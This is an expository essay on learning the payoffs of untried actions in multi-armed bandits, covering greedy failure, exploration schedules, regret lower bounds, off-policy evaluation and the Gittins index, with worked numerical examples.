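# Learning counterfactual payoffs from repeated experience, and where it fails

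## What experience shows about an action that was not taken

An agent that learns from repeated experience chooses an action, sees the payoff, and uses the result to choose better next time. The simplest formal version is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines (one-armed bandits) that look identical but pay differently. Researchers have worked on it since 1933, in large part because of medical trials, where a doctor picks one of several treatments for a patient and sees how well it works before the next patient arrives. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) adds newer examples, such as a news site that picks a headline for each visitor.

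A doctor who gives a patient one drug sees how the patient does on it, but not how the patient would have done on another. Choosing well requires comparing actions, including those not taken, so an agent needs beliefs about what those actions would have yielded. The question is when experience can correct those beliefs.

### The learning loop

A Bayesian agent keeps explicit probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible world, and each world specifies how likely every action is to give each payoff. The agent chooses an action and receives a payoff. It then multiplies the probability of each world by how likely that payoff was in that world, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The new probabilities are its posterior, which serves as the prior for the next round. Slivkins proves that updating round by round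 gives the same posterior as updating once on the whole record.

What the agent can learn this way depends on how much it sees in each round. With bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the action it chose. With full feedback, it sees the payoffs of all the actions, though it still collects only the payoff of the chosen one. Slivkins's example of full feedback is an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up in the evening how every stock did. In an intermediate case, a shop that sells a song at some price knows that the customer would also have bought it at any lower price, but not whether she would have paid more.

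A naive agent might always choose the action with the best total payoff so far. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that this rule is optimal under full feedback, where the agent sees every action's payoff, if payoffs are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution each round. An investor who sees every stock's return gives up no information by buying one stock and not another. Under bandit feedback, the agent sees only the payoff of the action it chose, so its choices determine what data it collects. Earning well now and collecting useful data then become competing goals, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes.

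### Two questions that share a name

The question of what another action would have yielded can refer to either of two quantities. The first is the action's value, which is its average payoff in the rounds in which the agent takes it. The agent can learn this by trying the action. The second is the action's counterfactual payoff, which is what it would have yielded in a particular past round when the agent did something else. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between what usually happens after an action and what would have happened in a specific episode.

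Nobody observes a counterfactual payoff. As Shpitser and Pearl (2012) explain in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, no experiment can both treat and not treat the same person. The next round doesn't help, because it involves a different patient. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) includes this limit in its account of bandits, where each round uses a new unit and no experimenter can run one mechanism twice on the same unit with conflicting inputs.

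Even a large amount of data may not show what an action that was not taken would have done in a particular case. Suppose each of two drugs cures half of all patients. In one population, the same patients respond to both drugs. In another, every patient responds to exactly one. If a trial gives each patient one drug at random, the cure rate will be about half for each drug in both populations, however many patients enrol. Suppose a patient takes the first drug and stays ill. The second drug would also have failed if she belongs to the population where the same patients respond to both, but it would have cured her if she belongs to the other. The trial results are about the same either way, so they don't reveal her counterfactual payoff from the second drug.

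Experiments can still establish some counterfactual claims, and Shpitser and Pearl work out exactly which ones. Experiments cannot establish how often two treatments would both work on the same person without an extra assumption, such as that the second drug cures everyone the first drug cures. Given equal cure rates, that assumption would imply that the population is the first one, but it comes from outside the data.

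None of this matters for choosing the next treatment. If the doctor can't tell in advance which patients respond to what, the two drugs are equally good in both populations, and she can choose on their values alone. An agent that only wants high payoffs from independent rounds needs to know the values of its actions, but not their counterfactual payoffs. However, it may fail to learn even the values.

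### Two actions and two worlds

Here is a small example. The agent can take action A or action B in every round, and it considers two worlds possible.

| World | Agent's probability | A pays each round | B pays each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 5 | 10 |
| Bad | 0.6 | 5 | 0 |

Payoffs don't vary from round to round within a world, so the two questions above have the same answer here. If the agent knew B's value, it would also know what payoff B would have given yesterday.

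B's expected payoff is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. A pays 5 for certain. An agent that looks only at the current round (the bandit literature calls it greedy) therefore takes A, and receives 5. What has it learned? A pays 5 with probability 1 in both worlds, so Bayes' rule gives

P(good | A paid 5) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4.

The agent's beliefs have not changed, so it takes A again, with the same result. After a million rounds, it still gives the good world probability 0.4 and still estimates B's payoff at 4, which is wrong in both worlds.

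A single trial of B would show which world the agent is in, because the payoff is 10 in the good world and 0 in the bad one. But the agent's low estimate of B keeps it from running the trial that would correct that estimate. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the general pattern, in which an agent that wrongly believes an action is poor may not get the feedback that would expose the mistake.

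Making the mistake larger doesn't change the agent's record either. *Musings on Exploration* makes this point about actions an agent is sure it won't take. Suppose B pays 1,000 in the good world and the agent gives that world probability 0.004, so B's expected payoff is again 4. If the good world is the real one, the agent now forgoes 995 in every round, but its record is the same as before.

### Why the odds never move

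The example is a special case of something more general, which follows from the Bayes update in Slivkins's textbook. Take any two worlds, w and v, and let h be the agent's record so far. The agent takes action a and receives payoff r. Then

P(w | h, a, r) / P(v | h, a, r) = [P(w | h) / P(v | h)] × [p(r | a, w) / p(r | a, v)],

where p(r | a, w) is the probability of payoff r when the agent takes a in world w. The probability that the agent would choose a in the first place has dropped out. It depends on the record and perhaps on a coin flip, but not on which world is the real one, so it is the same above and below the line.

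Now suppose that w and v differ only in the payoff from B. When the agent takes any other action, the last factor is 1 whatever the value of r, so the odds between w and v don't change. They therefore stay at their prior value, which is 0.4 to 0.6 (two to three) in the example, for as long as the agent does not take B. This holds even if payoffs are random, provided each action the agent takes has the same payoff distribution in both worlds.

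The odds between the good world and the bad one stay fixed, though their probabilities can change. An agent might start with probability 0.2 for the good world, 0.3 for the bad one, and 0.5 for a third in which A pays 3. The first payoff of 5 rules out the third world and raises the other two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. Both have doubled, but the odds are still 2 to 3, so the agent is no better able to tell the good world from the bad one.

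The proof depends on two conditions. First, the choice of action must not itself be evidence about the world, as it would be if a better-informed adviser were picking the actions. Second, the agent must see only its own payoffs. If a neighbour tried B and described the result, the agent could learn about B without trying it.

The agent can also learn about B from A's payoffs if its prior links the two. In the example, A pays the same in both worlds, but this need not be so. If the agent knows that the two payoffs add up to 15, it can infer from the first 5 it gets from A that B pays 10. A weaker link can also be enough. Suppose that in the bad world A pays 5 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Each 5 then multiplies the odds of the good world by 1/0.9. After three of them, the probability of the good world has risen from 0.4 to about 0.48. B's expected payoff is now 4.78 against 4.74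 for A, so the greedy agent switches to B without deliberately experimenting.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, turn this into an exact test for problems with finitely many candidate worlds. They call a world a decoy for the true one if its best action has the same value in both worlds but is not the best action in the true one. When the good world is real, the bad world is a decoy, because its best action, A, is worth 5 in both worlds and B would have been better. When the bad world is real there is no decoy, because the first trial of B would rule out the good world. Their theorem covers a greedy learner that starts with one sample of every action, receives noisy payoffs, and acts on the world that best fits its data. If the true world has a decoy, the learner has some positive chance of taking the decoy's best action forever. If there is no decoy,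 the learner's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The chance of getting stuck may be tiny, but decoys are common, and greedy learning fails on almost every instance of several standard problem families, including those in which payoffs are a linear function of the action.

Slivkins's textbook shows that a greedy agent that is properly Bayesian can fail to ever try the action that looks worse at the start. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability of this failure is at least the initial gap between the two actions' expected payoffs. This is because updating can raise or lower the estimated gap but does not change it on average. In histories where the agent switches, the gap has fallen to zero or below by the time it does. In the rest, the gap is at most 1, so their share must be at least the initial gap to keep the average the same. Dividing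 the payoffs in the example by ten gives a gap of 0.1, so the agent must fail at least 10% of the time. The actual failure rate is 100%, because A's payoffs give no information about B.

### What the loss is, and what the agent could do about it

The standard measure of the loss is regret, which is the number of rounds times the value of the best action, minus the summed values of the actions the agent took. An agent that always takes A has a regret of 500 after 100 rounds in the good world and zero in the bad one. The agent can't tell which figure applies, because computing regret requires the value of B.

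Payoffs in later rounds may count for less than payoffs in the present one. Discounting represents this by multiplying a payoff t rounds ahead by g^t, where g is between 0 and 1. If g = 0.9, a payoff of 5 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 50, and a payoff of 10 in every round is worth 100.

An agent that considers later rounds can choose a policy instead of just A or B. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation the agent may meet, such as "always take A" or "take B once, stay with B if it pays 10, and otherwise go back to A for good". The second policy involves exploration, which means taking an action that doesn't look best now. An agent may explore because a rule makes it act at random in, say, one round out of a hundred, or because it could learn something from the trial. The value of information is the expected gain in later payoffs from what a trial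 may reveal, before subtracting any expected loss in the trial round. For B, it comes from a 0.4 chance of earning 5 more in each later round. Whether that justifies an expected loss of 1 in the trial round depends on how many rounds remain and how steeply the agent discounts them.

### When a trial does reveal an action's value

All of this assumes that trying B would show the agent what B is worth. One trial is enough in the example, but only because B pays either 10 or 0. Most payoffs are noisier, so the agent has to try B often enough. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) repeats a classic case with two actions that each pay 0 or 1. A greedy agent samples each of them once. If the better action returns 0 and the worse one returns 1, the agent never tries the better action again, because the worse action's average stays above 0. Suppose the better action pays 1 in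 nine rounds out of ten and the worse one in five out of ten. The agent then gets stuck this way with probability 0.1 × 0.5, or one time in twenty, even though it has tried both actions.

An agent must also survive trying an action to use what it learns. *Musings on Exploration* gives the example of a pilot near the ground who tries flying downward. She learns the action's payoff but has no later round in which to use that knowledge.

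The trial must also not change the payoff it measures. The agent wants to know B's payoff when it takes B routinely, but it observes the payoff when it takes B as an experiment. For a slot machine, the two payoffs are the same. They can differ in Newcomb-like problems, where the payoff depends on someone's prediction of what the agent will do, because a predictor may treat a one-off experiment differently from a habit.

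## How much can be learned about an action that is rarely taken

An agent that never tries B keeps its prior odds about B's payoff. An agent that occasionally tries B can improve on those odds, but how much depends on the number of times it tries B, which may stay small even over a very long run.

Suppose B's payoff varies from round to round with standard deviation σ, the typical distance between a payoff and the average. If the agent averages the payoffs from n independent trials, its estimate of B's value has a standard error of σ/√n, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many trials.

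Suppose σ is 1 and the agent decides independently at random in each round whether to try B. If it tries B with probability 0.01, then 10,000 rounds give about 100 trials and an error near 0.1. If the probability is instead 1/t in round t, the expected number of trials over the same 10,000 rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8, and the error is near 0.3.

| Rounds | Trials at rate 0.01 | Error | Trials at rate 1/t | Error |
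|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 9.8 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 14.4 | 0.26 |

The agent loses much less payoff with the falling rate. If B yields 1 less per round than the best action, the agent loses about 10,000 over a million rounds by trying B at the fixed rate, and about 14 by trying it at the rate 1/t. But at the rate 1/t, the agent would need around 10^43 rounds to try B 100 times.

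### Trials that thin out but never stop

At the rate 1/t, the share of rounds that the agent spends on B goes to zero. It is about one in a thousand after 10,000 rounds and about one in 70,000 after a million. Yet the trials never end, provided that each coin flip is independent of the others. The chance that the agent makes no trial after round m, up to and including round N, is

m/(m+1) × (m+1)/(m+2) × … × (N−1)/N = m/N,

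because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. After round 10,000, the agent has an even chance of trying B again by round 20,000, and a 99% chance by round 1,000,000. As N grows, m/N goes to zero, so another trial is certain to come eventually. The same argument then applies to the trial after that. *Musings on Exploration* uses the term density-zero exploration for this kind of schedule.

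This would fail if the probability declined slightly faster. If the agent tries B with probability 1/t² in round t, the same cancelling gives a chance of m/(m+1) that it never tries B again after round m. For m = 100, that chance is about 99%. In general, independent events keep happening forever if their probabilities add up to infinity (the second Borel–Cantelli lemma). The sum of 1/t is infinite, but the sum of 1/t² is about 1.64.

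It also matters whether trials are independent across rounds. Suppose the agent draws a single random number between 0 and 1 at the start and tries B in every round t where that number is below 1/t. The probability of a trial in round t is still 1/t. But an agent that draws 0.3 tries B in rounds 1, 2 and 3 and never again, and half of all agents stop after the first round.

### The fewest trials a good learner can make

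How many trials of an inferior action does an agent need if it wants to do well whatever the world is like? Lai and Robbins answered this in 1985, in a theorem that *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) states as a minimum number of trials. Over T rounds, for large T, the expected number of times the agent takes an inferior action B must be at least about

ln T / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between B's payoff distribution and that of the best action. D measures how much evidence one payoff from B gives, on average, that B does not pay as the best action does.

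The theorem covers only agents that do reasonably well in every world under consideration. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) requires the number of inferior choices to grow more slowly than any power of the number of rounds in each one. This excludes an agent that always takes A, because it errs in every round of a world where B is best.

If one action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, and both pay 0 otherwise, D is about 0.51 and the formula gives about 18 trials of the worse action in 10,000 rounds. If the better action pays 1 with probability only 0.6, D falls to about 0.02 and the number of trials rises to about 450. Actions with similar values take far more trials to tell apart because D shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the values. The trial counts are only a guide, because the theorem concerns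 the limit of very many rounds.

The proof in *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) derives the logarithm by considering a world in which the agent is wrong. In that world, the neglected action's average payoff is slightly above the best action's, and every other action is unchanged. Suppose payoffs follow a bell curve with σ = 1 and B is worse than A by 1, which makes D equal to 1/2. After n trials of B, the probability of equally discouraging results in the altered world is roughly e^(−nD), or 0.7% for ten trials. An agent that gave up on B after ten trials would, in the altered world, waste about 0.7% of 10,000 rounds on average, or 67 rounds. After 18 trials, the expected waste is about one round. With more rounds ahead, the same probability of error wastes more of them, so the agent needs more trials to justify giving up.

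Trying an action with probability 1/t in round t gives about ln T trials over T rounds, however close the two actions' average payoffs are. With normally distributed payoffs and σ = 1, the lower bound on the number of trials is 2 ln T divided by the square of the gap between those averages, so this schedule gives too few trials for any gap below about 1.4. For a gap of 0.1, the rate would have to be at least 200/t.

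If B is worse than A by 5, the bound gives less than one trial of B in 10,000 rounds. An agent can therefore learn that B is not worth taking, and lose almost nothing, without ever learning B's value precisely.

### Dividing by a small probability

Some agents don't keep a separate average for each action. They have one model that covers the world and their own behaviour, and they evaluate B by asking the model what payoff to expect on learning that they take B. This is the conditional expectation, and they can compute it as

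E[payoff | B] = E[payoff, counted only when the agent takes B] / P(B).

Suppose B is worth 0.5 and the agent takes it half the time, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the model overestimates the numerator by 0.001, its estimate of B's payoff is 0.502. If the agent takes B in one round out of a hundred, the numerator is 0.005, and the same error gives an estimate of 0.6. At one round in a thousand, the estimate is 1.5, which is impossible if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

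In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) proves a version of this for reasoners with limited computing power. In one example, a person sees the licence plate 7614829 and wants to bet on whether the number is prime. The answer is already fixed (it isn't prime, because it equals 271 × 28,099), but she can't work it out in her head. Using the density of primes and a few easy divisibility checks, she estimates a 22% probability that it is prime. An optimal polynomial-time estimator is an efficient algorithm for making such estimates, with a mean squared error that no other efficient algorithm can improve on by more than a small amount, ε.

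To estimate a quantity given a condition that holds with probability α, Kosoy starts with an optimal estimate of the quantity, counted as zero when the condition fails. Kosoy then divides this by an optimal estimate of whether the condition holds and limits the result to the possible range. This gives an optimal estimator for the cases where the condition holds, but the allowance grows from ε to ε/α.

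The same work also gives a calibration guarantee. Among the cases where the estimator's answer is between a and b, the true average is also between a and b, to within √(ε/α), where α is now the share of cases that get such an answer. With ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.014 if that share is half of all cases, 0.1 if it is one in a hundred, and 1 if it is one in ten thousand, which makes the guarantee worthless for a payoff between 0 and 1.

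This is to be expected of an estimator known only to have a good overall score. If it is off by 1 in one case out of ten thousand, its mean squared error rises by only 0.0001. An agent's model could therefore be very accurate overall but very inaccurate in the rounds where the agent takes B. *Musings on Exploration* makes this point about agents that evaluate actions by conditioning on them, and adds that the problem begins well before the probability of the action reaches zero. Kosoy's results limit how large the error can be, but do not imply that it must be large. An agent with good independent information about B can still estimate B's payoff well.

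### Judging a policy from another policy's records

Statisticians meet the same division when they use old records to judge a new policy. Suppose a doctor gave drug B to a random 1% of her patients, and a hospital wants to know how patients would do if everyone got it. Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each recorded payoff by

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability of the action under the old one)

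and averages over all the records. Here each patient on B gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and everyone else gets 0. The estimate is correct on average as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes.

An estimate can be correct on average and still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose B cures half of all patients, and the doctor gave it to each of 10,000 patients with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each patient whom B cured adds 10,000/10,000 = 1 to the estimate. In about 61% of such records, B cured nobody and the estimate is 0. In about 30% it is 1, and in the remaining 9% it is 2 or more, though a cure rate can't exceed 1. These estimates average 0.5, the true cure rate.

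The variance grows with a sum that *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) analyses. Each action contributes its squared probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy always takes one action, which the old policy took with probability p, the sum is 1/p. The sum reaches its minimum of 1 only when the two policies are the same, so in the worst case over possible payoffs, the best way to collect data about a policy is to follow it. Large sets of actions make the problem worse, as *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) notes. If a music service picks among 10,000 songs with equal probability, it has to give each play of a song a weight of 10,000 when it estimates the payoff of always playing that song.

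One common remedy is to cap the weights. *Double Clipping* (2023) explains that a company can avoid annoying its users by randomising little, but it then gets occasional huge weights. In the drug example with p = 0.01, a cap of 10 would make the estimate much steadier but systematically too low, averaging 0.05 instead of 0.5.

A better formula would not fully remove the difficulty. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) proves a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method. The bound depends on the same weights, and inverse-probability weighting matches it under suitable conditions. To do better, the hospital needs information about the drug that is not in the records.

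### When there are no trials

If the doctor never gave anyone B, there is nothing to reweight. How much do the records then reveal about B? Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, gave his name to the standard answer, which is to fill in the missing payoffs with the lowest and then the highest values they could have. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) writes out the formulas for outcomes of 0 or 1. If a share p of patients took B and did well at rate m, the average outcome if everyone took B lies between

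p × m and p × m + (1 − p).

Suppose 100 patients out of 10,000 took B and 60 of them recovered. If the doctor chose those patients herself, perhaps because they looked strong, then without further assumptions the recovery rate if all 10,000 took B could be anything from 0.006 to 0.996. If she chose them at random, the estimate is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.05. Random choice narrows the range this much because it makes the 100 patients representative of the rest. But if nobody took B, the range is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and adding a million more patients on drug A would not narrow it.

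The records also can't show which drug works better. They can never rule out that each patient would have done just as well on the other drug, so the range of possible differences between the drugs always includes zero. For this reason, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes such bounds as often uninteresting in practice.

Bounds on unknown payoffs can be useful when a policy only sometimes takes untried actions. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies such bounds to matching reviewers with papers, using the reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence. Some pairings that a new matching policy would make could not have occurred under the old one. If these make up 5% of the new policy's pairings, and ratings are available for the rest, the unknown ratings can change the average rating by at most 5% of the scale's range.

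To narrow the range for B itself, the agent has to assume some connection between B and actions it has tried. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) starts from Manski-style bounds and considers a smoothness assumption, that similar cases have similar payoffs. A doctor might know that one extra milligram of a drug changes the recovery rate by at most 10 percentage points. If 5 milligrams cure 60% of patients, 6 milligrams must cure between 50% and 70%. The range for 10 milligrams is 10% to 100%, so the assumption helps much less with a dose far from any she has tried.

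### Learning about one action from another

Stronger assumptions can determine the value of an untried action exactly. In a linear bandit, the agent knows a list of features for each action, and the action's value is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. If the agent has found that an action with features (1, 0) is worth 0.2 and one with features (0, 1) is worth 0.5, it can infer that an action with features (1, 1) is worth 0.7. If the two estimates have independent errors of 0.1 each, the error of the sum is about 0.14. Extrapolation increases the error further, to 1 for an action with features (10, 0). If an action has a feature that no tried action shares, the agent can't determine its value from the actions it has tried.

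A greedy agent may never gather the data for these inferences, because it can keep choosing an inferior action if the true world has a decoy. Slivkins and colleagues also describe the absence of decoys as a property of actions, which they call self-identifiability. It means that learning the value of any inferior action is enough to show that the action is inferior. Two actions whose values add up to a known number, such as 15 in the earlier example, have this property.

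In most linear bandits, an agent that always takes the action that looks best can get stuck on a worse one. Suppose the agent sets two switches, each up (+1) or down (−1), and the average payoff is 0.8 times the first switch plus 0.2 times the second. The best setting is up–up, which is worth 1, while up–down is worth 0.6. Suppose also that noise in the early samples leads the agent to estimate the weights as 0.4 and −0.2. Up–down then looks best, and its estimated payoff of 0.6 matches the average the agent gets. The agent estimates that up–up is worth only 0.2, so it never tries it again. Repeating up–down doesn't correct the weights, because it only shows that the first weight minus the second is 0.6, which is one equation for two unknowns.

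A greedy agent can succeed with the same kind of payoffs if its situation varies. For example, a news site might choose between two articles for each visitor. An article's features are (1, 0) if it matches the visitor's interests and (0, 1) if it is only new to her, and the site doesn't know how much either feature is worth. Both articles match some visitors' interests, and both are only new to others. Whichever articles the site shows these visitors, it learns what each feature is worth. It can then choose correctly when one article matches a visitor's interests and the other is only new to her.

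Slivkins and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear problems in which each action's features vary from round to round. Their result holds if the features vary independently across actions and each action's features, taken over all rounds, point in every direction of the feature space. Very small variations are enough in principle, although earlier guarantees on regret weaken as the variations shrink. If one action always has a feature that the others never have, a decoy can exist again, and the greedy agent may never learn that feature's value.

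When the greedy agent succeeds, little of that success is due to its algorithm. Slivkins and colleagues show that in a problem without decoys, any algorithm that stops taking actions it has identified as inferior has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. On the news site, the variety of visitors provides the information that an experiment would otherwise have to supply.

Their results also assume that the true payoffs are among the candidates the agent considers. This is a strong assumption when the agent considers only linear payoffs. For example, two medicines may each help a patient when taken separately but harm her when taken together. A doctor who adds up the separate benefits will be confident but wrong about the combination, and more trials of either medicine alone will not reveal the error.

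### Small tests and other agents' trials

Sometimes the agent can try a smaller version of the action. *Musings on Exploration* gives two examples in which a full trial might be disastrous. A government can use modelling and small tests in uninhabited areas to learn what firing its whole nuclear arsenal would do. Physicists who worry that a very powerful particle accelerator could destroy the vacuum can look for the relevant physics at lower energies.

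Both examples assume that the world in which the full-scale action is disastrous differs from the harmless world in some way that small-scale tests can detect. If it doesn't, the tests have the same results in both worlds and leave the prior odds between them unchanged. The essay argues that such hidden dangers are improbable to begin with, because a physical law that applies only when someone takes one particular action needs extra bits to describe. In a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, twenty extra bits cut the weight about a millionfold.

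A commenter on the essay objects that the prior also contains simple hypotheses that predict well until some critical point and then switch to something manipulative, so no earlier evidence helps then. The commenter adds that, for all anyone knows, only experiments energetic enough to risk destroying the vacuum could show what kind of vacuum we live in. The disagreement is about how much prior weight to give to worlds that look the same in low-energy tests, so those tests can't settle it.

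The agent may also watch someone else take B. The argument behind the Lai and Robbins bound depends on how often the agent sees B's payoff, whether or not the agent took B itself. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) therefore bases its lower-bound argument on how many times each action is observed. If a neighbour takes B 18 times and reports the payoffs, her trials can replace 18 of the agent's own. This assumes that B's payoffs follow the same distribution for both of them, and that she didn't decide when to take B based on the payoff she expected. If she takes B only on days when she has reason to expect a good result, the agent will overestimate B's payoff.

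An agent with enough computing power could simulate the neighbour. Another comment on *Musings on Exploration* suggests this for agents that use logical inductors (algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time) and that force themselves to try unlikely actions. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same choice, and see how that agent's action relates to its payoff. It could learn this way even about a choice it will face only once. Some of the simpler agents would make a forced trial they can't recover from, but the commenter expects these to be few. The inference assumes that the payoff depends on the action in the same way for both agents, which may be false if someone can predict the simpler agent but not the more complex one. In reply, the essay's author agrees that an agent could learn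 from others faster than it seems, but says it wouldn't explore any less, because the standard design still forces infinitely many trials over the agent's lifetime.

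## When trying an action is not worth its cost

An agent that tries B on a random schedule learns about B whether or not the knowledge is worth having. An agent that plans ahead can compare what it would lose by trying B with what it might gain later. Sometimes the loss outweighs the gain, so the agent has a good reason never to find out B's payoff.

### How likely the good world must be

In the two worlds from before, A always yields a payoff of 5, while B yields 10 in the good world and 0 in the bad one. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the good world and g its discount factor. After trying B once, the agent stays with B if it yielded 10 and returns to A if it yielded 0.

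Always taking A is worth 5/(1 − g). Trying B first is worth

10p + g/(1 − g) × [10p + 5(1 − p)],

where the first term is the expected payoff in the trial round and the rest covers all later rounds. Trying B is better when the second amount exceeds the first. Multiplying both by (1 − g)/5 turns this condition into 2p(1 − g) + g(1 + p) > 1, which simplifies to

p > (1 − g)/(2 − g).

The threshold is about 0.09 at g = 0.9 and about 0.01 at g = 0.99. At g = 0 it is 0.5, as expected for a greedy agent, which considers only the current round. The agent in the original example has p = 0.4, so it tries B if g is above 1/3. It gains nothing by waiting, since A's payoffs don't change p and the agent would face the same choice in the next round.

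Now suppose the agent starts at p = 0.05 with g = 0.9. Trying B is worth 0.5 in the first round and 47.25 afterwards, or 47.75 in total, while always taking A is worth 50. The agent therefore never tries B, even in the world where B pays 10. In that case, it collects a discounted total of 50 when it could have had 100.

Not trying B is reasonable given the agent's prior. If twenty such agents all tried B, with one in the good world and nineteen in the bad one, as their prior implies, the one in the good world would gain 50 and the others would lose 5 each, a net loss of 45. The agent in the good world would have done better to try B, but nothing in its record distinguishes it from the other nineteen.

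The general rule is easier to see in odds. Suppose B pays G more than A in the good world and L less than A in the bad one. Trying B is worthwhile when

p/(1 − p) > (1 − g) × L/G.

A large enough prize can therefore justify a trial even when the prize is very unlikely. In the earlier variant where B gives 1,000 with probability 0.004, the greedy agent never tried B. With g = 0.9, the required odds are only about 1 to 2,000, and the agent's odds are about 1 to 250, so an agent that plans ahead tries B at once. The rule counts L for only one round, which assumes that the agent can return to A afterwards.

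A fixed number of rounds has an effect similar to a discount factor. With N rounds left and no discounting, the threshold is 1/(N + 1), so an agent with p = 0.05 tries B if it has at least 20 rounds left. Longer horizons and higher discount factors lower the threshold towards zero, but for any g below 1 some priors are still below it. A higher prior could put the same agent above the threshold without any new evidence.

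### Deciding when to give up on a noisy action

When B's payoffs are noisy, one trial isn't enough to judge B, so the agent has to decide after every payoff whether to try B again. The statistician John Gittins found a way to make this decision by giving each action a single number.

The Gittins index of B is the fixed payment per round at which the agent is indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying B first with the payment as a fallback. The agent prefers to try B first whenever the payment is below this index. When one trial reveals everything about B, the index is 10p/(1 − g(1 − p)).

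| Probability of the good world | B's expected payoff | Index at g = 0.9 | Index at g = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 8.70 | 9.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.45 | 8.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 5.03 |

A's index is 5, because A always yields 5. The agent tries B when B's index is higher, which gives the same answers as the threshold formula. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, split the index into the expected immediate payoff and an upward adjustment for uncertainty that the agent could resolve by taking the action. At p = 0.4 and g = 0.9, B's adjustment is 4.70, more than half of its index.

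Always taking the action with the highest index maximises expected discounted payoff if the actions' payoffs are independent and the agent discounts by the same factor every round. But an action's index changes only when the agent takes that action. If B's index drops below 5, the agent switches to A, whose index stays at 5. B's index then stays where it was, so the agent never returns to B.

To see how often this goes wrong, suppose that B pays 10 with probability 0.8 in the good world and 0.2 in the bad one, and otherwise pays 0. B's value is 8 in the good world and 2 in the bad one. Each payoff of 10 multiplies the odds of the good world by 4, and each 0 divides them by 4. At g = 0.9, B's index falls below 5 when the probability of the good world falls below about 0.16. An agent that starts with that probability at 0.4 lowers it to 0.14 after a single 0, so it gives up on B if the first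 trial pays 0. If the first trial pays 10, it keeps trying B until it has seen more 0s than 10s.

In the bad world, the zeros are certain to take the lead eventually. In the good world, this happens with some probability q. The first payoff is 0 with probability 0.2, which puts the zeros ahead immediately. It is 10 with probability 0.8, and the tally then has to fall by two steps, each with probability q. So q = 0.2 + 0.8q², and the solution that applies is q = 1/4. In the good world, then, one agent in four abandons an action worth 8 and takes 5 for the rest of its life. At g = 0.99, the agent waits until the zeros lead by three, which happens in the good world with probability (1/4)³, or about 1.6%.

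An agent that waited for more evidence before abandoning B would make fewer of these errors. If the agent with g = 0.9 waited until the zeros led by two, it would wrongly abandon B in one case out of sixteen instead of one in four. But its expected discounted payoff at the start would be slightly lower, 56.47 instead of 56.75, because it would spend longer on B in the bad world.

### The incomplete-learning results

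Economists have studied this problem in pricing. A shop that doesn't know its customers' demand can learn how many will buy at a given price only by charging it. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* credits Rothschild (1974) with showing that the shop's problem is often a two-armed bandit. Rothschild found that a seller choosing from a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even if it follows the optimal policy. It may settle permanently on a less profitable price. Two shops with the same demand and the same prior can therefore end up charging different prices because their first few buyers behaved differently.

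Brezzi and Lai (2000) extended the result to any number of actions with discounted payoffs. Their claim also generalises a theorem of Banks and Sundaram (1992) for priors with finitely many candidate worlds, like the one in the example above. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) quotes this claim and adds that the result depends on discounting. Kelly proved in 1981 that, without discounting, the structure of the index rule leads to complete learning.

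Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, summarise the incomplete-learning theorem as saying that no policy is guaranteed to find the best action. That is too strong, because independent random trials at the rate 1/t eventually reveal B's value, although they don't maximise discounted payoff.

Mersereau and colleagues study actions whose payoffs all depend on one unknown number. If every action's average payoff rises or falls with that number, the agent learns the number whatever it does, and the optimal policy settles on the best action with probability one. This guarantee can fail if one action's payoff doesn't depend on the number. Like A in the running example, that action gives the agent no information about the number, so an agent that once prefers it will keep taking it. They prove, for normally distributed payoffs,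 that when this uninformative action is the best one for some values of the unknown number, an optimal agent has a positive chance of settling on it permanently when another action is better.

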